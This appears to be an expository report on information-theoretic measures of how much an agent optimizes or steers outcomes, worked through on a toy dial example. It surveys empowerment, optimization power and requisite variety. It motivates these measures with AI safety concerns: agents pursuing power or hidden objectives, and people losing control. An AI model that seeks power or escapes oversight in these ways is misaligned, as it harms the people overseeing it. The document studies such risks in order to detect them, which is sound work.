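# Measuring how much an AI system steers the world toward particular outcomes

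## What does it mean to measure how much an agent steers the world?

An agent steers the world when its actions change what happens. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room, a chess program steers the position on a board, and an AI system with broad access to a company's computers may steer much more. Researchers in cybernetics, physics, robotics and AI safety have tried to measure this, usually in bits. Their measures give different results, sometimes even in very simple cases, in large part because "steer" can refer to several different quantities.

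People mostly evaluate AI systems with benchmarks, which set a task, such as finding a price in an online shop, and record whether the system completes it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) point out that writing these tasks takes a lot of human labour. They add that the scores can fail to reveal that a system is pursuing an objective outside the measured scope, or gaining abilities that no task tests.

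The second weakness matters more for safety, because worries about advanced AI are seldom about a task that anyone has listed. The usual argument is that agents with very different final goals would find the same few things useful: staying in operation, acquiring resources, gathering information and improving their own thinking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups many of these under power, since each adds to an agent's ability to pursue whatever goals it has. An evaluator who accepts this argument would rather monitor power in general than guess every way an agent might gain it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want such a measure to recognise when an AI system is amassing power and to notice when people are losing theirs through many small handovers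 that are each unremarkable.

The research group Dovetail reports on its wiki page *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The page also gives a counterexample to defining an optimizer as anything that narrows the range of outcomes. A bottle cap drastically narrows where the water in the bottle can end up, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer.

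### The dial example

A toy case that one can compute by hand helps to keep the measures apart. Take a dial with positions 0 to 7. It starts at X, a random position, with all eight equally likely. The agent turns it by A steps, where A is also a number from 0 to 7, and the dial comes to rest at

Y = (X + A) mod 8.

"Mod 8" means the count wraps round, so one step past 7 is 0. The resting position Y is the outcome, and the agent's goal is Y = 0. If the agent does nothing, A = 0, the dial stays where it started, and Y is equally likely to be any of the eight positions. These equal probabilities are the dial's *default distribution*, which is how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing or were absent.

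Similar set-ups appear in earlier work. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game in which one player picks a row of a table, a second player sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. The dial is a table of this kind, with eight rows for X and eight columns for A. Ashby notes that if the second player always makes the same move and no column contains a repeated entry, the outcomes vary as much as the first player's moves do. This is the dial's default. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* uses a single bit that a controller may leave alone or flip, which amounts to a dial with two positions.

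### Potential influence, actual effect and attainment

Potential influence is what an agent could bring about. An agent that sees the dial's starting position and can turn it by any amount could set it to any position. The agent has this potential influence even if it never touches the dial.

An agent's actual effect is the difference its behaviour makes. The agent that never touches the dial has no actual effect, however much it could have done.

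Attainment is the probability that the agent reaches a given goal when it tries to. For the goal Y = 0, an agent that always turns the dial back to 0 has attainment 1. An agent that has misread its instructions and always sets the dial to 4 has attainment 0, although it influences the dial just as strongly. Attainment can also be high when the agent has no influence. If the dial is welded in place at 0, for example, every agent has attainment 1.

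Researchers who use these measures are usually careful about the distinction, but readers of a headline number may miss it. Song and colleagues warn that a high score on their measure reflects what an agent does to its environment, whether or not that advances its task. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list several measures, from the influence a person could exercise to the goals the person could attain, and note that none of them is "the amount of control the human exerted".

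### Four quantities from information theory

Nearly all the measures are built from four quantities, and the dial gives a one-line calculation for each.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable. For the outcome Y it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible values y. With eight equally likely positions,

H(Y) = 8 × (1/8) × log₂ 8 = 3 bits,

or three yes-or-no questions' worth of uncertainty. If the agent always returns the dial to 0, the entropy falls to zero. It also falls to zero if the agent always sets the dial to 4, so low entropy cannot be all there is to control. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control and say plainly that control requires more.

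*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another: I(X;A) = H(X) + H(A) − H(X,A), where H(X,A) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose the agent sees only whether the dial starts on an odd or an even number, and turns it one step if odd and not at all if even. Then

I(X;A) = 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit.

Someone who watched only the agent's hand would learn one bit about the dial's starting position. The formula is symmetric in its two variables, so it doesn't show that the starting position causes the action and not the reverse.

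*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)]. For the agent that always reaches 0, compared with the default,

D = 1 × log₂ [1 / (1/8)] = 3 bits.

A clumsier agent that reaches 0 half the time, and otherwise lands evenly among the other seven positions, scores about 0.6 bits, only a fifth of the perfect agent's score. The order of the two distributions also matters. The divergence from the default to the perfect agent, D(Q‖P), is infinite because the default produces positions that the perfect agent never does.

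*Channel capacity* is the most information that can pass from an input to an output, over all ways of choosing the input: C = max I(A;Y), where the maximum runs over every probability distribution for A. If the starting position is known, the eight possible turns lead to eight different resting places, and using them equally often gives

C = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A mechanical stop that allowed only turns of 0 to 3 steps would cut this to 2 bits. If whoever reads the outcome doesn't know the starting position, capacity drops to zero, because the resting position then looks equally random no matter which turn was made.

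Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain in *Empowerment* (2005) why capacity and mutual information measure different things. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action and on what the actions do. Capacity depends only on what the actions do, because it is the maximum mutual information over all possible action frequencies. It assumes complete freedom to choose the actions, which makes it a causal quantity and well suited to measuring potential influence.

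Four agents at the same dial show how much the numbers can differ. Each can see where the dial starts and turn it by any amount, so each has a capacity of 3 bits.

| What the agent does | Entropy of Y | KL divergence from default | Information from A to Y, start known | Chance that Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 3 bits | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Turns it by a random amount | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
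| Always returns it to 0 | 0 | 3 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Always sets it to 4 | 0 | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the third row is correct, even though the agent has perfect control of the dial. Mutual information compares what followed an action with what the agent's own behaviour produces on average from the same starting point. If the agent always responds to a given start in the same way, there is no difference between the two. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, once the goal is given, an agent that pursues it deterministically generates no information from actions to outcomes. Competent pursuit of a goal tends to be deterministic, so this is close to the normal case, and a low score may not mean weak control.

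The second row shows the opposite problem. The random turner changes where the dial rests in seven trials out of eight, but the overall distribution of Y is the same as if the turner had been absent. KL divergence from the default is therefore zero, while the mutual information is as high as it can be.

### What a measure has to fix first

Each of these numbers depends not only on the agent but also on a set of outcomes, a time horizon and a comparison case that someone has to choose.

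A measure of how much an agent steers the world depends on what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feel of the moving hand counts too. Klyubin and colleagues count only what reaches the agent's own sensors. A neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your score. This definition suits a theory of how animals adapt, but it is poorly suited to safety evaluation because an AI system's unperceived side effects may be the ones that matter. Song and colleagues therefore define their version over the underlying states of the environment.

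The dial example is just as sensitive to this choice. If we attach a lamp that the agent can set to any of four colours and include the colour in the outcome, capacity rises from 3 bits to 5, even though the colour doesn't matter to anyone. If we instead record only whether the dial rests at 0, the default entropy falls from 3 bits to about 0.54, so the perfect agent removes only about 0.54 bits of uncertainty, even though it behaves exactly as before.

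The choice of horizon can change the measured capacity just as much. Suppose the agent turns the dial three times in a row. If only the final position counts, capacity is still 3 bits. If the whole sequence of positions counts, the agent can choose among 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, and capacity is 9 bits. Published measures differ on this point, so a figure in bits is nearly meaningless unless its horizon is stated. Klyubin and colleagues usually read the sensor once, after a fixed number of steps, whereas Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the entire path within a window. Song and colleagues pick a future moment at random, with nearer moments more likely.

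The comparison case is the hardest choice to defend. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how improbable a result would be if no optimization were going on, which requires some account of the world without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes that account explicit as a default distribution, which describes what one expects if the agent does not act or takes some default action. A commenter on the 2023 paper objected that finding the right default is more or less the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but working out how much harder already requires most of the information the measure was meant to provide.

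On the dial, A = 0 is an obvious default. But if a caretaker would have set the dial to 0 half the time in the agent's absence, the perfect agent's KL divergence falls from 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. For an AI system working in an office, the alternative might be an empty desk, last year's model or a human employee, and the mathematics gives no basis for choosing among them. Capacity and mutual information avoid this problem only because they compare the agent's actions with one another, so they give no information about what would have happened without the agent.

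### How the measures arose

Most of the early work had nothing to do with AI risk. In 1956, Ashby asked how a regulator keeps an organism's vital variables within limits when the surroundings keep disturbing them. His law of requisite variety ties the regulator's success to the number of distinct responses it has. Between 1999 and 2004, Touchette and Lloyd approached the problem from physics, first in a short letter and then at length in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, where they model a controller as a communication channel and bound what it can gain by observing the system.

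In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv shifted attention from what a controller does to what it could do. They proposed *empowerment*, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses, as a utility function that might serve any animal or robot. Yudkowsky's 2008 post defined *optimization power* as the improbability of doing at least as well according to the agent's own preferences. *Causal Entropic Forces*, by Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), proposed a physical link between intelligence and entropy maximization, using the entropy of the future paths open to a system.

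Estimates for language-model agents date only from 2025. Earlier work mostly used environments small or idealised enough that researchers could write down the probabilities. That isn't possible for an agent that browses websites and writes free text, so Song and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the agent's influence from records of what it did.

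## Can optimization be measured by how unlikely the result was?

Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal starts from the idea that a strong optimizer hits a small target. To score a result, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own preferences. Then find the probability, under the default distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent got. The optimization power of outcome x is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

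OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default).

Each extra bit means that the default was half as likely to produce a result at least as good. On the dial, position 0 comes up by default one time in eight, so an agent that reaches it scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If the agent regards all other positions as equally bad, it scores zero bits for reaching any of them, because the default result is always at least that good.

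An agent that ranks all eight positions can get intermediate scores. Suppose it prefers lower numbers, so 0 is best and 7 is worst. By default the dial rests at 0 or 1 two times in eight, so position 1 scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Position 3 scores 1 bit, and position 7 scores 0. When an agent's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the average score. An agent that wants only 0 and reaches it half the time therefore gets 1.5 bits.

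Unlike KL divergence, this measure depends on the agent's goal. The agent that misreads its instructions and always sets the dial to 4 has a KL divergence of 3 bits from the default, but an optimization power of zero for the goal Y = 0. An agent can also score above zero by luck. If it never touches the dial, the dial is still at 0 one time in eight, so the agent averages 0.375 bits. If it instead prefers lower numbers, it averages about 1.09 bits.

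The number of bits can also be read as a measure of how long a random search would take. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) models a searcher who draws random points until one lands in the target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the searcher needs 1/p draws on average, and the score in bits, −log₂ p, is the base-2 logarithm of that number. A result that takes eight draws on average scores 3 bits, and one that takes a million scores 19.9 bits.

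### Choosing the default distribution

The simplest default is to count all outcomes as equally likely, which *Measuring Optimization Power* allows when there are finitely many. The score then depends on how many bad outcomes are on the list. Suppose a program must print a whole number, smaller numbers rank as better, and it prints 0. It scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits, and about 66 if it can handle twenty. If the list included countless ways of breaking the laws of physics, even an ordinary object would score extremely high as an optimizer of "the laws of physics hold".

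A realistic default distribution solves the physics problem because it gives zero probability to outcomes that break physical laws. But it requires an account of what the world would be like without the agent. In 2012, Alex Altair, an AI safety researcher, asked whether "without the agent" means that the matter making up the optimizer has vanished or that it is present but idle, and what being idle would mean for a forest fire or for evolution.

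One reader suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise as the baseline. For a program that acts only through a network cable, every possible signal would be equally likely. This baseline separates skill from physical reach, so a paralysed person doesn't count as a worse optimizer for being unable to raise an arm. Altair replied that noise is not neutral, because a car with random inputs jerks about and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still.

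*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, suggests choosing a reference agent instead, such as one that always takes a null action. Running this agent from the same starting conditions gives the probability of each outcome. This at least gives experimenters a baseline they can record, although the choice of reference agent is still open.

Altair's 2023 *Draft: Introduction to optimization* accepts that no single choice of probability distribution is right. Its example is a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. An observer who knows nothing might spread the probability evenly over all the space between the two planets. One who knows how much energy the fuel releases would consider only the outcomes that use that much energy. The more an observer assumes, the less surprising a safe landing becomes, and the fewer bits of optimization the rocket scores.

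Critics raised a further difficulty in 2023. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any particular turn, but you expect to arrive. The friend gets a high score only if the baseline is random turns, which would rarely end at the airport. Your actual beliefs don't provide that baseline, because you know where the friend is heading and expect to arrive whichever way the friend turns. To get it, you would have to forget the friend's purpose and keep everything else you know, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent. This suggests that the measure can be used to score an agent that someone has already identified, but not to find one.

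### Does full knowledge remove the surprise?

Someone who knows exactly how an agent works is not surprised by anything it does. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that nothing would be an optimizer to an observer who knew everything.

The reply in the same discussion used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. Being certain that the robot would succeed doesn't change the score, because the probability describes the room without the robot. The score goes up if you become more confident that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy.

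That answers the objection as stated, but the default probability still depends on what the observer doesn't know. The agent scores 3 bits on the dial only because nobody knows where the dial will start. If you know that it starts at 5 and that nobody else will touch it, the default probability that it ends at 0 is zero, and the agent scores infinitely many bits. If you know that it starts at 0, the agent scores none. If you know everything about a deterministic world, those are the only two possible scores for an all-or-nothing goal.

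A controlled experiment avoids part of this problem. The experimenter sets up the same messy room repeatedly, with and without the robot, and compares what happens. The probabilities then come from variation between trials rather than from anyone's state of mind, but the experimenter still has to decide which conditions may vary.

*Measuring Optimization Power* treats a highly optimized result as strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. A commenter objected that this resembles a familiar misuse of p-values. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good has only a 1 in 1,024 probability of occurring by chance. To infer an optimizer, you also need to know how likely the result would be if one were present.

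### Difficulty and resources

The score depends on the result and the default, so it doesn't show how the agent achieved the result. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum post, compared two tasks. In one, a program receives x and z and must find a y such that x + y = z, which is subtraction. In the other, it receives a logical formula and must find true-or-false values that make the formula true, a problem for which nobody knew an efficient general method. One can arrange the tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. A pocket calculator doing the subtraction would then score as many bits as a program that could solve any such formula.

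Another complaint in that discussion was that exhaustive search, which tries every option in turn, gets the maximum score. The post's author replied that the resources a search uses count through their effect on the outcome. If someone will smash the machine in a year and the search takes longer than that, the search achieves nothing and scores zero. On this view, the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm alone.

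This defence works for a measure of power in the ordinary sense, but it also means that a foolish king can score higher than a brilliant peasant. When a reader of the 2008 post asked how the measure differed from wealth, Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization power in an arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A later comment on the same post distinguishes power, which you can observe without knowing how a mind works, from effort, which depends on the method of search. The number of random tries is the effort that one very poor method requires. A related measure is the number of random options someone would have to draw, keeping the best, to do as well as the agent did. This report uses that count again when it discusses limits on optimization.

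In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, and calls Yudkowsky's quantity "absolute optimization". He also subtracts the average score that the system's default behaviour would reach over the same period, so that a system gets no credit for doing nothing. Plotting the bits over time might reveal more than the final figure does. For example, an agent that invests would accept worse states for a while and then overtake a steadier one.

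### How much better is the result?

An ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that an AI system might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and that such a system is nothing to fear. A reader replied that this is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

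Uncertain outcomes cause more trouble. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares an agent that gets the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability to one that gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. An ordering alone isn't enough to determine which did better. On the dial, with low numbers preferred, averaging the bits gives 2.21 for the first agent and 1.99 for the second. But those figures would be the same whether the best position was much better than the next one or only slightly better. Altair answers that optimization means moving up an ordering, and that only agents need numerical utilities, because they have to choose between gambles.

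Others have tried to include utilities directly. A *utility function* u assigns each outcome a number so that a rational agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so a sound measure of optimization shouldn't depend on either.

Altair's 2012 proposal fails this test. He wanted constant optimization power to mean exponential growth in expected utility, so he tentatively divided the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. A version for two distributions divides the gain over the default by the absolute value of the default expected utility. If position 0 on the dial has utility 1 and the others have utility 0, the perfect agent raises expected utility from 1/8 to 1 and scores (7/8)/(1/8) = 7. Adding 1 to every utility changes no preference but lowers the score to about 0.78. Altair defended the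 proposal by suggesting that utility may have a natural zero, where an agent has no resources and so can't do anything.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility as its excess over the worst outcome's. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the default's excess utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Shifting or stretching the utilities no longer changes the score, but changing the worst outcome does, even if that outcome never happens. Suppose position 0 on the dial is worth 7, position 1 is worth 6, and so on down to 0. Reaching position 0 then scores 2 bits. Adding an outcome worth minus a million, with zero probability, raises the score to 3 bits. The post says this fault lets someone push the score arbitrarily low, but under its formula, adding such an outcome moves the score back towards Yudkowsky's. The repaired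 measure is also useless for the all-or-nothing goal, because all the excess utility comes from position 0 and so every agent scores zero.

### Optimization as shortening a description

John Wentworth relates utilities to bits in a different way in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). A code can give every possible state of the world a label made of 0s and 1s. An efficient code gives short labels to states that are likely under some probability model M, so the label for state x is about −log₂ P(x | M) bits long. Wentworth defines optimization as changing the world so that its state takes fewer bits to describe, on average, under a fixed code. For example, if houses have short labels and heaps of lumber have long ones, a builder who turns lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

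This turns out to be equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Take any utility function u over finitely many outcomes and any positive number α, and set

P(x | M) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where Z is the total of 2^(αu) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The label for x is then log₂ Z − αu(x) bits long. Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, the shortest average label and the highest average utility go together. If utilities have no upper limit, the labels may be infinitely long, and only the differences between their lengths mean anything.

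The average label length is also the sum of the entropy of the actual outcome and the KL divergence of its distribution from M. So Wentworth can describe any expected utility maximizer as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model.

However, the number of bits depends on α, which can be chosen freely. On the dial with utilities 1 and 0 and α = 1, position 0 has a label of 2.17 bits and the other positions have labels of 3.17 bits. The perfect agent saves an average of 0.875 bits compared with the default. If we write the utilities as 10 and 0 instead and keep α = 1, the agent saves 8.75 bits for the same behavior. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives this as the reason the equivalence, though exact, doesn't supply a useful measure of optimization power.

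A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a related example, in which the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent hates a random quarter of them. Avoiding all the hated states narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, a reduction of 0.42 bits, however terrible those states are. In Wentworth's code, the reduction could be any positive number of bits, depending on α.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

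Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, returned to the problem later in 2023 and wrote down what a good measure should do. It should take the default distribution p, the distribution q that the agent's action produces, and the utility function u, and return a score with these properties:

1. Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
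2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. If expected utility is the same as under the default, the score is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If an agent flips a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two actions, its score is the weighted average of the scores for those actions.

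They added an informal seventh criterion, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. They hoped for a measure that relates to utility the way information relates to probability.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure meeting the six formal conditions is just expected utility in some choice of units. Condition 6 requires the score to be an average over outcomes, with a fixed number for each outcome. Condition 5 requires those numbers to rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the utilities, rescaled and shifted. Condition 4 fixes the shift by making the default average zero, so only the scale remains free. One qualifying measure is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The perfect agent on the dial scores 7/8 on this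 measure.

So the six conditions are compatible, but the measures that satisfy them give little information beyond expected utility. Some clever choice of stretch might still be interesting, though MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the result as moderately strong evidence against that.

Yudkowsky's measure meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the rest. The paper's counterexample for condition 5 has three outcomes, equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 3 and a score of −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. Another produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, which gives it an expected utility of only 2 but a score of half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher because the default does at least as well as the middle outcome two times in three but matches the best only one time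 in three, and the measure depends only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how little the best one adds.

The measure fails condition 4 because the idle agent on the dial scores bits without changing anything. It fails condition 1 when two outcomes become tied. If position 1 gradually becomes as good as position 0, the score for reaching 0 stays at 3 bits until the values are equal, then suddenly drops to 2.

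One reader objected to condition 5 with the example of someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. It isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization. The reply was that a measure might reasonably credit only useful optimization, but this shows that the conditions already favour desirability over difficulty. Anyone who wants to measure difficulty therefore has a reason to drop conditions 4 and 5.

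### Counting only the disturbance that was needed

Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, suggested a measure that drops condition 6 instead. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. The agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good in expected utility. Any disturbance beyond that minimum does not raise the score.

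MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by KL divergence. If an agent improves on the default distribution p, its score is the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the agent's. If the agent makes matters worse, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore the default expected utility. They proved that this measure meets the first five conditions.

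An agent that reaches the goal with certainty can score infinity even if the goal was already likely by default. On the dial, the only distribution as good as the perfect agent's is the one that always gives 0. The default p gives the other seven positions a total probability of 7/8, while p′ gives them none, so D(p‖p′) is infinite. It would also be infinite if the dial rested at 0 by default 99% of the time and the agent raised that to 100%.

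Reversing the order of the two distributions for gains fixes this. The minimum of D(p′‖p) is 3 bits for the perfect agent, which matches Yudkowsky's score, and about 0.01 bits for the agent that closes the last 1%. The reversal has no drawback here, because expected utility still determines the score and a larger gain still gets a higher score. The table compares the measures on the dial, with utility 1 for position 0 and utility 0 elsewhere.

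| What the agent does | Yudkowsky | Altair (2012) | Garrabrant, as printed | Garrabrant, gains reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 0.38 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches 0 half the time, otherwise lands evenly elsewhere | 1.5 bits | 3 | 0.46 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Always returns it to 0 | 3 bits | 7 | infinite | 3 bits |
| Always sets it to 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.19 bits | −0.19 bits |

The last row shows what Garrabrant's idea adds to plain KL divergence. Always setting the dial to 4 departs from the default by 3 bits but lowers expected utility only slightly, from 1/8 to 0. A small disturbance would make up the loss.

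Without condition 6, the score applies only to a whole distribution of results, so individual results have no scores to average. An evaluator would have to estimate the distribution from many trials, and choosing the default would still be difficult.

### Attempts since 2023

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel said they had no plans to continue the search. MacDermott later worked on a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts its behaviour.

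Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, returns to measuring bits relative to a baseline. The paper defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. In the central example, an agent repeatedly divides its budget among bets on the state of the world, at odds set by a baseline belief r. If the agent knows the true probabilities q, the logarithm of its budget grows by at most D(q‖r) per round. If the baseline is already correct, the budget doesn't grow. The agent in this example bets on the world without changing it, so D(q‖r) measures how much more the agent knows than the baseline and can't be used to measure steering.

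*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes optimizing power as an input instead of calculating it from results. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a power level k, a target utility function and a starting distribution, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the expected utility never falls. As k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on outcomes with utility near the maximum, and the expected utility approaches that maximum.

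Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each outcome x by e^(ku(x)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The same formula gives the least-disturbance distribution in the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure. On the dial, the Boltzmann optimizer reaches position 0 with probability 1/8 at k = 0, about 0.28 at k = 1 and about 0.9997 at k = 10.

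But k does not measure power on a common scale. A rule that picks the best outcome whenever k is above zero also fits the definition, so k = 1 could mean a 28% chance of success or a 100% chance. Within the Boltzmann family, doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling k, and Wentworth's bits had the same problem. Cross and colleagues can ignore this because their theorems concern the limit of unlimited power, where the units no longer matter. For example, they prove that an agent whose values differ from people's at a single state can still drive expected human value to its minimum in that limit. This result applies to a finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally.

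## How much variety and information does control require?

Yudkowsky's score and its successors start from the result an agent achieved, while cybernetics studies what a controller needs before it can achieve anything. The controller needs enough different responses and enough information to choose among them. Both requirements can be stated exactly in bits.

### Ashby's law

Ashby derives his law from the kind of table described earlier, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. On the dial, these are the starting position and the turn. Here is the part of the table for an agent that can add only 0 or 4:

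| Start | Add 0 | Add 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

No number appears twice in a column, so an agent that gives the same response to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes. If there are d disturbances and the agent has r responses, it must use at least one response for d/r or more of the disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. The agent therefore can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than d/r.

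With two responses and eight starting positions, the agent can reduce the number of possible outcomes to four at best. It can do this by leaving the dial alone if the dial starts between 0 and 3 and adding 4 otherwise, so that the dial always ends between 0 and 3.

The *variety* V of a set is the base-2 logarithm of its size, so the law of requisite variety becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

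Here that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. To hold the dial at a single position, the agent needs all eight turns.

Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success. An agent that can turn the dial by 0, 1 or 2 steps can confine it to three positions, the fewest the law allows. An agent that can turn it by 0, 2 or 4 steps also has three responses but can't confine it to fewer than four positions, because an even turn never moves the dial from an odd number to an even one.

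Entropy gives a version that also covers disturbances that are not equally likely. Write X for the disturbance, A for the response and Y for the outcome. Once you know the response, each disturbance corresponds to exactly one outcome, so you are as uncertain about Y as you are about X. Learning the response can't increase your uncertainty on average, so

H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A) = H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(A),

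where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once you know A. The last expression is Ashby's law with entropy in place of variety. The one before it is stricter, because it credits a response only as far as the response depends on the disturbance. The agent that turns the dial by a random amount uses all eight responses, so H(A) is 3 bits, but I(X;A) is zero and the agent removes no uncertainty at all.

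In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected his law to a theorem from Claude Shannon's information theory. The theorem concerns a noisy telephone line with a second line for sending corrections. The capacity of the second line limits how much noise the corrections can remove.

Many systems also absorb disturbances passively. For example, a thick wall evens out the temperature in a house that has no thermostat. Principia Cybernetica's online encyclopedia entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this buffering by subtracting a constant K from the right-hand side of the law.

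### What a system can do and what it will do

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply Ashby's law to people and institutions that want to stay in control as AI spreads. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense requires setting and revising goals, requisite variety, subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

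Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will do. A boiler may be powerful enough to heat a house in a blizzard, but if the owner has capped its output to save fuel, the house will still get cold. They argue that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. In the dial example, suppose an agent could make any turn but its program only selects 0 or 4. It has 3 bits of intrinsic variety but 1 bit of effective variety, so at least four positions remain possible.

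Intrinsic variety is a kind of potential influence, which empowerment also measures. Effective variety is closer to behaviour, but the random turner shows that it still isn't the same as actual effect.

AI can change either side of Ashby's inequality. It can give people more responses, as the protein-structure system AlphaFold did for medical research, or take responses away. Chin and colleagues cite evidence that endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They also discuss the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna shrank its workforce, later admitted it had gone too far, and started hiring again.

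AI can also increase the number of disturbances. Checking fake evidence takes much more work than generating it, which puts pressure on courts. Machine-written papers have overwhelmed moderators at scientific archives. In the extreme case, AI would create more disturbances than any human institution could respond to. People would then lose control of things they care about, even if no AI system had gained control of those things.

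Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. Rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually remove some of its possible responses. If a delivery company gives its drivers little discretion, they behave more predictably but are less able to respond to a closed road. Restrictions on an AI agent's actions presumably involve the same trade-off.

Chin and colleagues don't count the varieties in their examples, so their analysis doesn't yield a number. They also accept that a designer may not know in advance what disturbances a social system will face. Their use of the law can explain how someone lost control but can't yet show how close someone is to losing it.

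In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the law to language-model agents. An agent's output variety covers the tool calls, text and other actions it can produce. Its internal variety covers the differences between situations that its context and memory can represent. Wang and colleagues argue that the smaller of the two must match the variety of the environment. With the dial, for example, an agent leaves at least four possible positions if it has all eight turns but can tell only odd from even, or if it sees the exact position but has only two turns.

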